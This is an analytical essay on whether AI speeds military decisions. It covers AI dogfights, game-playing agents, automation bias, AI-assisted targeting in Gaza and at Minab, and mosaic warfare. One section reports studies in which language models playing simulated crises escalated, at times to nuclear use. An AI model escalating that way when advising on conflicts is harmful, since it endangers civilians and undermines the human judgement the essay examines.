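The tests show that software can send a target's details from a sensor to a suitable weapon in seconds, if engineers have connected the two in advance and the link holds. They also give good reason to think that AI can draft plans for a well-defined problem much faster than a staff can, and sometimes better. Both help prepare a decision, but the published results do not separately report how long the person with authority took to make it, or whether that person chose well.

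The officers involved did not describe this as a reason to move authority down to the weapon. Ohlund pointed out that an air battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber attack, and instead prepares options for the general who does. At the 2024 experiment, Major John Donaho complained that a target exposed for 10 or 20 minutes leaves no time for "15 telephone operators" to pass a message up and the answer back down. He proposed replacing the operators, but the commander in California would still make the decision for forces spread from New Jersey to Australia.

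## What do AI dogfights and game-playing systems show about fast decisions?

Dogfights and computer games set software against an opponent who is trying to win, which most of the targeting experiments did not do. In the best-known contest, on 20 August 2020, an AI agent beat a US Air Force pilot 5–0 in simulated air combat.

### Five fights in a simulator

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, organised the AlphaDogfight Trials as a first step in its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. Eight teams entered software that could fly a simulated F-16. They competed for three days to earn a match against a human pilot, according to Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that hosted the event. Falco, built by a small company called Heron Systems, won the competition and faced an instructor with more than 2,000 hours in the F-16, whom Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For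 Teaming With Humans* identifies only by his call sign, Banger. The five fights took ten minutes. Falco took 15 valid gun shots and Banger none, according to a Navy squadron commander's analysis in The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*.

Both sides flew the same simulated aircraft, so a better aircraft cannot explain the result, though it might explain the results in Korea. But deciding faster was only one of Falco's several advantages.

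The simulator gave Falco the exact state of both aircraft at every moment, while Banger had to follow his opponent through a virtual-reality headset. Falco could therefore skip most of the work of observing.

Falco also had finer control. The "gun" was a cone one degree wide and 3,000 feet long that damaged any aircraft inside it, so an agent could score just by keeping its nose pointed at the target. With a real gun, a pilot must also aim ahead of the target and decide when to fire. Benjamin Bell, Falco's lead developer, credited many of its wins over other agents to smoother aim. Falco adjusted its controls about ten times a second, which is faster than a person can react, while many of its rivals seemed to do so about 50 times a second. Falco still won, which suggests that beyond some point deciding more often did not help.

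Falco had none of the habits that training rules instil in pilots. To avoid collisions, American pilots in training must stay 500 feet apart and may not take near-head-on gun shots. The simulator enforced neither rule and both aircraft routinely broke them, but Banger said his training made him uncomfortable with such shots, and Falco exploited this. The Navy commander estimated that a pilot has about three seconds to aim, judge and fire a head-on gun shot while avoiding the other aircraft, so faster decisions probably did help Falco here.

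G-forces cannot explain the score, because Banger was sitting in a chair and felt none either. In a real aircraft, not feeling them would help the AI. The last fight included a long turn at nine times the force of gravity. The Navy commander had once endured that force for about 30 seconds in a centrifuge and then gone home to rest.

These accounts do not separately measure how much reaction time contributed. DARPA could have measured this by delaying Falco's responses by a quarter of a second in some fights and making its information less precise in others. Five fights against one pilot are also a small sample, although Banger, unlike Falco, could adapt between fights. In the fifth fight, Banger dived to the minimum permitted altitude. At earlier trials, Heron's agents had flown below that altitude in almost half of defensive situations, but Heron had since fixed the fault.

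### Into real aircraft

Between 2022 and 2024 the ACE team flew AI agents in the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team went from installing the first agents to dogfighting crewed F-16s in less than a year. It changed more than 100,000 lines of software over 21 test flights. The dogfights began with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, a gap that closes in little more than a second. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off but never had to during the dogfights. Copp (2024), in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, reports that Air Force Secretary Kendall rode in the aircraft in May 2024 as it pursued a crewed jet.

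Breaking Defense reported that the X-62A also stayed within human norms for safe flight, unlike the simulated aircraft of 2020. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, told reporters that the purpose was to show that such agents could be tested safely, according to Defense One (2024). That is a sensible aim for a first test, but officials would not say who won, so the public does not know whether the AI could still win in real aircraft while following those norms.

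The flights also left out much of what makes air combat difficult. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, notes that VISTA did not use real-world sensors, operate in contested environments or face uncooperative adversaries.

The work has since moved to ordinary F-16s. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying one of several F-16s fitted with a kit called VENOM, which leaves the jet's core software unchanged. A pilot stays in the cockpit and can flip a switch between human and AI control. DARPA will use these aircraft in its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, which is aimed at combat between groups of aircraft beyond visual range. By September, AI systems were routinely flying mock dogfights within visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*.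 CCA stands for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which are uncrewed jets. In 2024 the Air Force expected to field more than a thousand of them within a decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

*A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) reports that combat beyond visual range has gradually become the main kind of air combat. It rewards different abilities from dogfighting. When a missile flies for a minute, firing a quarter of a second sooner makes almost no difference. It matters more to judge correctly whether a radar contact is an enemy, whether to fire now or wait for a better shot, and which aircraft should take which target. The enemy will also be trying to corrupt the information used to make those decisions. Brigadier General James Valpiani, then the programme's manager, said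 in DARPA's announcement that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI will perform in such conditions. DARPA has not yet published a result for AI against human pilots in combat beyond visual range.

### Games with a speed limit

Games show the effect of speed more clearly because researchers can slow the software to roughly human pace and see how much of its advantage is left.

In the strategy game StarCraft II, players build bases and direct hundreds of units in real time. A player who gives orders faster can pull back damaged units in one place while attacking in another. In December 2018, Google DeepMind's AlphaStar won all ten games against two professionals. DeepMind said AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than the professionals, and took 350 milliseconds to respond, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1*.

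Critics objected that AlphaStar's average action rate hid short bursts. *Did AlphaStar just click faster*, a forum post that links to one such analysis, gives rates of over 1,000 actions a minute for five seconds at a time. A burst like that adds only about 83 actions to a ten-minute game of 2,800, so it would hardly change the average, but it could decide a battle. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* points out that a fair comparison must also allow for mouse accuracy, the difference between combat and other actions, and the camera. AlphaStar could see more of the map at once than its opponents. A prototype that DeepMind limited to a camera view like a person's lost the one game it played.

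DeepMind then imposed tighter limits on AlphaStar. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes a version that could take at most 22 actions in five seconds and had to move a camera around. It needed about 110 milliseconds to act on what it observed, and waited 370 milliseconds on average between observations. It still placed above 99.8% of ranked players on the European server.

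Vinyals and colleagues concede that there is "no universally accepted notion of fairness" in matches between humans and AI. The professional player who vouched for the limits on AlphaStar was also a co-author of their paper. AlphaStar kept some advantages, such as being able to select units anywhere on the map, though it seemed not to exploit them. It also played under anonymous accounts, so opponents had little chance to study its weaknesses. An expert quoted by Garisto (2019) thought it was not yet close to world-champion level.

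Two results in the paper help separate speed from skill. A version of AlphaStar trained only to imitate human games ranked above 84% of players. Further training against other versions of itself raised that to 99.8%, although the interface was designed to hold it to human speeds. In a simplified version of the experiment, both lowering and raising the action limit made AlphaStar weaker. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agent may have spent its training perfecting small fights instead of learning a wider range of strategies.

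OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a game between teams of five. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) put its average reaction time at 217 milliseconds, compared with about 250 for a person in a laboratory. They could not find reliable figures for professionals, who may well take longer than 250 milliseconds in a crowded game. The software may have gained a bigger advantage from receiving all the visible information at once, whereas people have to click around the map to see it. The game was also restricted to 17 of its 117 playable characters, and fixed scripts bought the equipment.

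In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0, then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. Humans abandoned more than two-fifths of the games it won, but it still won 99% of the games they finished. OpenAI also trained a second agent from scratch in the final version of the environment. This agent won more than 98% of its games against the one that had defeated the champions, even though both had the same reaction time. Training a skilled agent to value results six to twelve minutes ahead also made it stronger.

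Speed still mattered in these games, but much of the software's success came from making better decisions. The results support Kendall's later argument, that machines may come to judge better than people, at least as well as they support his earlier one, that a person in the loop is too slow.

### Language models in simulated crises

A government facing an ultimatum may have hours or days to respond. A language model can recommend a response in seconds, but this saves time only if the recommendation is good. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment in which all five models tested tended to escalate simulated conflicts, with rare cases of nuclear use. They also describe a 2025 experiment with similar results for 12 newer models.

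Three studies give more detailed figures. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) put models in a repeated game that could end in war. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked models multiple-choice questions about what a state should do.

| Study | Models | Runs | Escalation |
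|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash | 21 games, 329 turns | Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of its games |
| *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* | Four, including GPT-5 | 320 games | War in 65% of games under the basic rules |
| Jensen and colleagues | Eight, from American and Chinese developers | About 380,000 answers, across all nuclear topics | In crisis questions, 8% to 23% of answers chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use, depending on the model; under 2% chose use |

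In Payne's game, both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Eight were concessions, and no model ever chose one. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two times the game's random accidents escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme choices to that level.

Language models escalated more in games with a known end point. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, telling the models that a game would last exactly ten periods raised the share of games ending in war from 65% to 100%. Letting them communicate cut that share to 42.5%.

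The deadlines limited the number of turns, not the time available to work out each move, so this result doesn't show that models panic when rushed. A known last turn also removes the threat of later retaliation, so attacking may be the best way to win under the rules. Payne adds that his deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so the scenarios themselves could explain part of the difference.

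The gap between Payne's 64% to 86% and Jensen and colleagues' under 2% is smaller than it looks, because Payne counted whole games while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns. A model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would do so at least once in about 27% of such games. The rest of the gap must come from other differences, such as the models, the scenarios and the presence of an opponent who was also escalating.

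Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times with the options in a different order. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts, and for 24% of the prompts the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks such a model once gets a fast answer, but asking again might produce a different one. Consistency doesn't guarantee restraint either, since Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

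None of these rates shows whether a choice was wrong. A nuclear threat might deter an invasion or provoke a strike, and Jensen and colleagues had neither correct answers nor human answers to compare with the models'. An earlier study they cite found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated US-China conflict. But *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) reports that systematic comparisons with people in realistic simulations remain scarce.

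### How far the evidence reaches

The strong results all come from decisions with a clear score and a simulator good enough for practice. Falco could learn within seconds whether a turn had brought its opponent into the cone, and it could repeat the exercise billions of times. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five played longer games, but each game ended with a winner, and they practised in the same game they later played against people. A political crisis has no score that everyone accepts and no reliable simulator. Even if a model wins Payne's game, a real government might not want the outcome.

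Supporters of automation can reply that these limits keep shrinking. Dota 2 games last about 45 minutes, so success is no longer limited to decisions that produce results in seconds. The ACE team moved agents from a simulator into a real jet, and VENOM has extended the work to standard F-16s. In 2020 a DARPA director, Tim Grayson, said machines were still a long way from battle management, yet within five years software was drafting battle plans in Air Force experiments. The language models in these studies are older than the best ones now available, so their escalation rates may already be out of date.

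This reply is convincing for air combat, where missile hits and aircraft losses can still be used to score longer engagements. It is weaker for crises, because a better simulator cannot determine how much risk of nuclear war a government should accept to keep a piece of territory. The AIR programme could provide the next useful evidence, if DARPA publishes results against human crews who use their own sensors, jam the AI's sensors and can break off the fight.

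## What happens to judgement when decisions come faster?

Deciding quickly usually means deciding on less information. A commander who waits may discover that the target is wrong, but may also lose the chance to hit a valid one. Waiting is better when the expected gain from better information exceeds the expected loss from delay.

Suppose a correct shot has value B, a wrong one has value −C, and holding fire or firing too late has value zero. If the commander fires now, the chance of picking the wrong target is e. Waiting lowers that chance to f, but there is a chance q that the shot will then be too late.

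Fire now = (1 − e)B − eC

Wait = (1 − q) × [(1 − f)B − fC]

The table works through two invented cases, in arbitrary units. In both, waiting cuts the chance of a wrong target from 10% to 4%.

| | Planned strike | Defensive shot |
|---|---|---|
| Value if right | 3 | 100 |
| Cost if wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that waiting is too late | 5% | 50% |
| Fire now | 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 10 = 1.70 | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 10 = 89 |
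| Wait | 0.95 × (0.96 × 3 − 0.04 × 10) = 2.36 | 0.5 × (0.96 × 100 − 0.04 × 10) = 48 |

For the planned strike, better information adds 0.78 to the value of the shot and delay subtracts only 0.12, so the commander should wait unless the chance of losing the target reaches about 31%. For the defensive shot, information adds 6.6 and delay subtracts 48, so a ship's captain should not wait unless the chance of being too late is below about 7%.

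The penalty assigned to a mistake can change either answer. Automated air defences have shot down friendly aircraft, and a penalty of 10 is far too low if the radar contact might be an airliner. With the other numbers unchanged, the captain should wait once the penalty for a wrong shot exceeds 525, more than five times the value of a right one. For the planned strike, if the penalty for a wrong target rises from 10 to 100, firing now scores −7.3 and waiting scores about −1.1, so the commander should not fire at all unless someone can get the chance of error below 3%.

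### Faster and more accurate at once

AI can improve speed and accuracy together. Software that reached the 4% error rate with no delay would make the planned strike worth 2.48 and the defensive shot 95.6, which beats every option in the table. The best tool in the Air Force's DASH 3 experiment was faster than the staff and more often right. A program can check a proposed target against every no-strike list, map and recent photograph in the time an analyst needs to open one, and the analyst can use the time saved on doubtful cases.

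Maven's accuracy depends on the conditions. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites 2024 Pentagon data in which Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. Those figures are old, and image recognition has improved since. People also see less in fog, so a fair comparison would need the analysts' accuracy in the same conditions. But a commander who knows only the software's average accuracy would trust it too much when visibility is poor.

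An enemy can create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a DARPA test in which engineers spent days training a sensor to recognise people with the help of a group of Marines. Eight Marines then tried to reach the sensor undetected, and all eight succeeded. Some somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. Newer software would probably detect a moving box, but an enemy can try a different trick. Camouflage already works in Ukraine, where a drone developer told Livingstone that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets.

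The number of errors can rise even as the error rate falls, if a staff strikes more targets. A staff that strikes 500 targets and gets 6% wrong makes 30 mistakes. If software cuts the error rate to 4% and the staff uses the time saved to strike 1,000 targets, it makes 40.

### The person who approves

Armed forces usually respond to these worries by saying that a person reviews the machine's recommendations. That person may have automation bias, the tendency to accept a recommendation without adequate checking.

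The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured how a computer aid affects people's decisions in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). They had 80 students fly a simulated aircraft while watching gauges. Half had a computer aid that announced when something needed attention. The students knew that the aid was very good but imperfect, and that the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it missed the event about 41% of the time, compared with about 3% for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges showed that it was wrong.

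Airline pilots made a similar error in an earlier simulator study by the same group, which suggests that student carelessness doesn't fully explain the result. The pilots were shown a false warning of an engine fire while the other instruments looked normal. Every pilot who received the warning shut the engine down, and many later remembered supporting signs of fire that had never appeared.

Experience with AI seems to affect how much people rely on it, but reliance doesn't rise steadily with experience. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to classify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then offered them advice from a person or a machine. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. Giving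 military analysts only a brief introduction to the software could therefore make them worse at judging it.

In the strike example, the value of review depends on how attentive the reviewer is. Suppose the software alone picks the wrong target 10% of the time. A reviewer who catches 60% of its mistakes cuts the error rate to 4%, and the strike is worth 2.36, as in the table. A reviewer who catches only 30% leaves an error rate of 7%, and the strike is worth 1.99, which is still better than firing at once. A reviewer who approves everything adds the delay but leaves the error rate at 10%, so the strike is worth 1.62, slightly less than with no review.

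Long queues, like the one that would leave Army staff 72 seconds per decision, push reviewers in that direction. More time helps only if the reviewer has something independent to check. In Airwars' fictional scenario, *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an analyst has three minutes to decide whether a man is a fighter. The evidence is a set of machine-translated messages in a dialect the analyst can't read, a computed risk score, and a chart of the man's online contacts. The analyst could study this evidence for an hour and still not know whether the translation was right.

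### What prediction leaves undecided

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay divide a decision into parts. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a vehicle is a launcher. Judgement means deciding how much each possible outcome is worth. In the table above, the 10%, the 4% and the chance of being too late are predictions, while the 3, the 10 and the 100 are judgements.

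Goldfarb and Lindsay treat AI as a technology that makes prediction easier. As prediction gets easier, people use more of it, and whatever they need to use alongside it becomes more valuable. An army with a thousand predictions a day has to judge a thousand times what a correct strike is worth and how bad a mistake would be. It also needs reliable data to make those predictions. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect automation to do well where the data are good and the values are clear, as when a missile is diving at a ship. They warn against automating too early when a goal looks simple but the data are poor.

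*The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) describes a similar division in British targeting practice, where a legal adviser addresses whether a strike would be lawful under international law and a policy adviser addresses whether it should go ahead. A lawful strike can still split a coalition or turn a community against the troops who depend on it for information. Summers points out that no fixed rule determines whether a lawful strike should go ahead. He thinks Western forces cannot maintain their present standard of oversight at machine speed, and wants allied governments to agree now on which judgements to reserve for people.

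In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, the strategy scholar James Johnson (2022) goes further than Goldfarb and Lindsay, arguing that automating the loop makes people more important at every level of command. He begins with Boyd's emphasis on orientation, and doubts that machine learning, which generalises from past data, can supply it in a war full of new situations and opponents who react. Commanders also have to interpret their superiors' intentions, the law and the rules of engagement. Johnson reasons that machines can't do these things, so the more an army automates, the more it will need people who can.

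Johnson also doubts that armies can confine AI to small tactical choices. Software that only sorts information still influences the decision, so it becomes harder to separate a machine's prediction from a person's judgement. He borrows the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea that accidents are worst in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that each part sets off the next before anyone can intervene. In such a system, a mistake about one building can lead to a diplomatic crisis the same day.

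The weakest step is the claim that machines cannot do what commanders do. Like Hunter and Bowen's similar claim, it has become less plausible as AI has improved. Future software might even estimate the political damage from a strike well, but someone would still have to decide how much damage the country should accept. The argument about coupling is stronger because it would apply even to very capable software, and it also applies to a very fast human staff.

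### Tired and frightened people

The best reply to all of this is that human judgement in war is often poor. In *Sleep, Sleep Deprivation, and Human Performance in Continuous Operations* (1997), the US Army sleep researcher Gregory Belenky described artillery teams that worked on simulated requests for fire for 36 hours without sleep. They calculated range and bearing correctly throughout, but after about a day they stopped updating the map that showed what was where. When researchers asked for fire on a hospital early on, the teams checked the map and refused, but later they fired.

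Software would have kept the map up to date and checked the hundredth request against it as thoroughly as the first. So machines do well at the part of the job that failed first in exhausted people.

Plenty of time does not guarantee a good decision. In August 2021, three days after a bomb killed 13 American troops at Kabul airport, American drone crews followed a Toyota around the city for about eight hours. They then killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general blamed confirmation bias, among other things. Although the crews had hours to find evidence against their belief that the car was a threat, they interpreted what they saw as support for it.

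On this view, because people make mistakes with or without AI, the relevant comparison is how many they make in each case under the same pressure. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined real strikes from the early use of AI in American targeting in Somalia. It found that civilian harm rose after AI was introduced, and it found no evidence that AI had reduced the harm. But the Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Maven began, so the rise may have had little to do with the software.

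### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The Habsora system gave the Israeli air force a longer list of buildings to hit, and a second system, Lavender, assessed people. In April 2024 the magazine +972 published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender had rated people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and at its peak had marked 37,000 as suspected militants. The army had checked a sample of several hundred and found the system right about 90% of the time. After that, the officers said, they needed to do little more than confirm that a target was a man, which took about 20 seconds, and one described himself as a stamp of approval.

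The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict who was one. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, and that military rules required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal definition. The two accounts conflict on what Lavender was but less on the reviews, since officers on a busy shift can spend 20 seconds on an examination that the rules require to be independent. The officers were anonymous, and outsiders cannot count how many reviews were that short. The military has not published review times that would refute the officers' account.

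If the officers were right about the error rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were wrongly marked. Checking every name for 20 seconds takes about 206 hours. Spending an hour on each would take 37,000 hours, a large but not impossible amount of work for an army at war, since 200 analysts working 60-hour weeks could finish in about three weeks.

Urgency also explains less than it seems to. The officers said the army often struck men at home at night, and a man may be home for only a few hours. But his identity does not change, so analysts could have established it days earlier and checked only his location on the night of the strike.

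### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*. Other counts are as high as 175, the figure in Turse's *Pentagon Report* (2026).

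There is strong evidence that the United States struck the school. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported in March that a preliminary American assessment had put the US at fault and that the military had then opened a formal investigation. Admiral Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. According to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the UN mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the nearby Revolutionary Guard compound. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but the White House rejected its report.

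The Pentagon had still not published its findings by 23 October, so most of what is known about the cause comes from unnamed officials who spoke to the press. EconoTimes relays Bloomberg's account, The Decoder summarises the Los Angeles Times's, and The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarises CNN's.

| Reported failure | Reported by | Did it need AI? |
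|---|---|---|
| Military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility | Bloomberg | No |
| Staff missed an analyst's note about the site, because two systems were not linked | Los Angeles Times | No |
| Officers ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for "expediency" | CNN | No; the targeting platform itself contained the alerts |
| Maven recommended the site, and some staff trusted its recommendations too much | Bloomberg | Yes |
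| Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site before the strike | Bloomberg | No |

These failures could all have occurred together, and the outcome may have depended on several of them. The false label came first. The analyst had noticed changes at the site years before the war, so the records were already wrong long before any software recommended a strike there. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators considered whether AI was to blame. It added that Anthropic's Claude model does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest.

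Maven's involvement is weak evidence that it caused the error. The software supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). If so, it would probably have been involved in a mistaken strike whatever the cause. Bloomberg's report of misplaced trust is more specific evidence, because it describes automation bias. Bloomberg also reported that Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, which may have removed the time when somebody would have looked at a recent photograph.

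The Pentagon replies that Maven does not select targets and that commanders make the decisions. David Petraeus, a retired general, has said he believes a person made the final call at Minab. Both statements may be true, and both are consistent with Bloomberg's account, in which people approved the software's recommendations.

Staff cuts are a rival explanation. In 2022 the Pentagon began a programme to reduce civilian casualties, partly by mapping where civilians were before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025 and also let lower-ranking officers authorise lethal force. Central Command's team for this work shrank from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026). Ten specialists using the same software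 might have caught the error, whereas one would probably have missed it even without any software, given how many sites were on the first day's list.

A slower staff working without AI made the same kind of mistake in 1999, when American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of faulty intelligence and killed three people. George Tenet, then the CIA director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin", according to TRT World.

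The school was a fixed building, and the United States chose the day the war began. There was some reason to strike early, since a facility might have emptied once the first bombs fell. But there was very little reason not to check the target in the weeks before, when there was almost no chance of losing it. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, and that argument applies whether a person or a program put the building on the target list.

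Since the strike, Central Command has used more AI to check its targets. *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a Yeshiva World article based on Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes that the command worked on with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir, which makes the software. Maven can now flag inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian. Staff also refresh planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. Comparing thousands of old entries with recent images is tedious work that suits a machine, and it is probably the best use of the time that faster targeting saves. But Maven still cannot correct the military's official databases, so a person has to act on its flags. If CNN's sources are right, people had ignored warnings before the strike at Minab.

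## Can commanders set the aims while machines assign the forces?

Officers who use Maven approve or reject targets that software has recommended. Under mosaic warfare, a concept DARPA outlined in 2017, software would also assign the forces, while people would set the aims and choose among the resulting plans. *Mosaic Warfare* (Clark, Patt and Schramm, 2020) gives the fullest account of the concept. DARPA sponsored the study at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank. Patt had been deputy director of the DARPA office behind the concept and ran a robotics and AI company.

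Proponents of mosaic warfare present it as one form of decision-centric warfare, which aims to win by deciding faster and better than the enemy while degrading the enemy's decisions. A destroyer carries its own radar, command centre and missiles, whereas a mosaic force would spread those functions over many cheaper units. For example, a frigate and several uncrewed vessels might replace three destroyers. Commanders could combine the units in many ways, but a human staff would struggle to keep track of them all.

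### One cycle of command

Suppose a commander wants to destroy a coastal radar by dawn. She enters the task, its location, its priority, the risk she will accept and an estimate of the enemy's strength. A machine controller lists the units it can reach, and she decides which of them it may use.

The controller then asks those units for bids, which are automatic messages giving each unit's position, condition and capabilities. A camera drone 20 km away with plenty of fuel makes a better bid than one 60 km away that is running low. Clark and colleagues compare this to a ride-hailing app, which finds a suitable car near the passenger. The controller combines the bids into force packages, estimates how each would fare, and proposes one or more courses of action. One might use two camera drones, a jammer and missiles from an uncrewed boat, and another might use a submarine.

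The commander picks a plan, or changes the task and runs the controller again. Her staff send the orders, although the controller might eventually do that too. The forces can recombine during the attack. If the enemy shoots down a drone relaying messages, a decoy drone can take over as the relay. Units that lose contact rely on their own sensors and a model of what the others are probably doing.

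By this point the commander has approved a task and a set of forces, but not necessarily each shot. An army could run this cycle and still require a person to approve every target, or it could leave that decision to the drones.

### Command follows communications

Network-centric warfare, an older concept, starts with the desired command structure and calls for a network to support it. Clark and colleagues expect jamming to break such networks, so they reverse the order and have each commander control the units she can reach. If jamming splits a force into three groups, each group gets its own commander. The controller keeps related tasks under one person, because two commanders who cannot talk might set conflicting priorities. It also leaves out units that are unnecessary or too hard to reach, so that no commander has too many to manage.

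This moves authority down to quite junior people, as mission command does. But a captain cut off from headquarters has no planning staff, and Clark and colleagues fear she would make poor decisions or fall back on habits the enemy can predict. They propose the controller as a substitute for that staff.

A drawback of the rule is that it gives authority to whoever has a working radio link, whereas Hill and Niemi would give it to whoever understands the situation best. An enemy who can choose which links to jam would also have some influence over who commands what.

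### Why count options?

Clark and colleagues follow Boyd in treating orientation as the stage to attack. They want to keep the enemy from knowing what a force is about to do even when the enemy can see it, because satellites and cheap sensors make forces almost impossible to hide. In *The Emergence of Decision-Centric Warfare*, Clark calls having more possible courses of action than the opponent an "optionality advantage".

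They measure complexity by counting the kill chains that a force package could form, then taking the natural logarithm of that number. Three destroyers that each fight alone form three chains, which gives a score of 1.1. Five sensors, three command units and eight weapons can form 5 × 3 × 8 = 120 chains, which gives a score of 4.8.

The score rises with every combination, including useless ones, and the enemy may not need to understand them all. Destroying the three command units would remove all 120 chains unless other units could take over their role. Clark also accepts that a government fighting for survival would be more likely to turn to attrition, in which the lethality and toughness of individual units may matter as much as decisions.

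### Three war games

CSBA tested the idea in three war games set in about 2035. In the first, American forces evacuated civilians from the Democratic Republic of Congo and helped its government resist an attempt to overthrow it. In the second, they confronted a regional power that was attacking its neighbours. In the third, they had to degrade a network of sensors and missiles in Tanzania and Kenya.

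Two American teams played each scenario separately, with forces of about equal capability. The traditional team planned much as staffs do today. The mosaic team had a command cell and three planning cells, each with a third of the mosaic units and a simulated controller. OR/MS Today's *Mosaic wargame series* (2019), which the same three researchers wrote, describes the controller as a heuristic, "not a true AI". It scored units against the commander's preferences and estimated results with simple attrition equations.

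| Measure | Result | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | In the third game, the lower quartile of mosaic scores was above the upper quartile of traditional scores | The enemy followed a script, so nobody could measure its confusion |
| Simultaneous actions | The mosaic team carried out more, but the gap narrowed in the third game | The mosaic team had more players |
| Planning delay | Shorter and more consistent for the mosaic cells | The traditional team had no equivalent software |
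| Overmatch (strength relative to the enemy) | The mosaic team varied it to suit each stage of the third game | The game simplified the mosaic units heavily |
| Losses | In the third game the mosaic force lost more units, but they cost less than a third as much | The game treated small units as expendable |

In the third game, both teams chose to attack in many places at once. The mosaic team accepted thin margins at first, concentrated on the main missile sites, then spread out again. It reached its objectives after two of the three phases. The traditional team lost too many expensive ships and aircraft to keep attacking in many places, switched to running one operation at a time, and never reached its objectives.

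These results are encouraging for the concept, but they cannot separate the effects of the new forces and the new software. CSBA could have tested this by adding a traditional team with a controller and a mosaic team with a human staff. The traditional team's methods may have mattered as well as its equipment. The gap in simultaneous actions narrowed largely because its returning players let subordinate units act more independently, which is ordinary mission command. Heavy losses later forced them back into detailed planning, and their fifth turn took so long that they had no time for a sixth.

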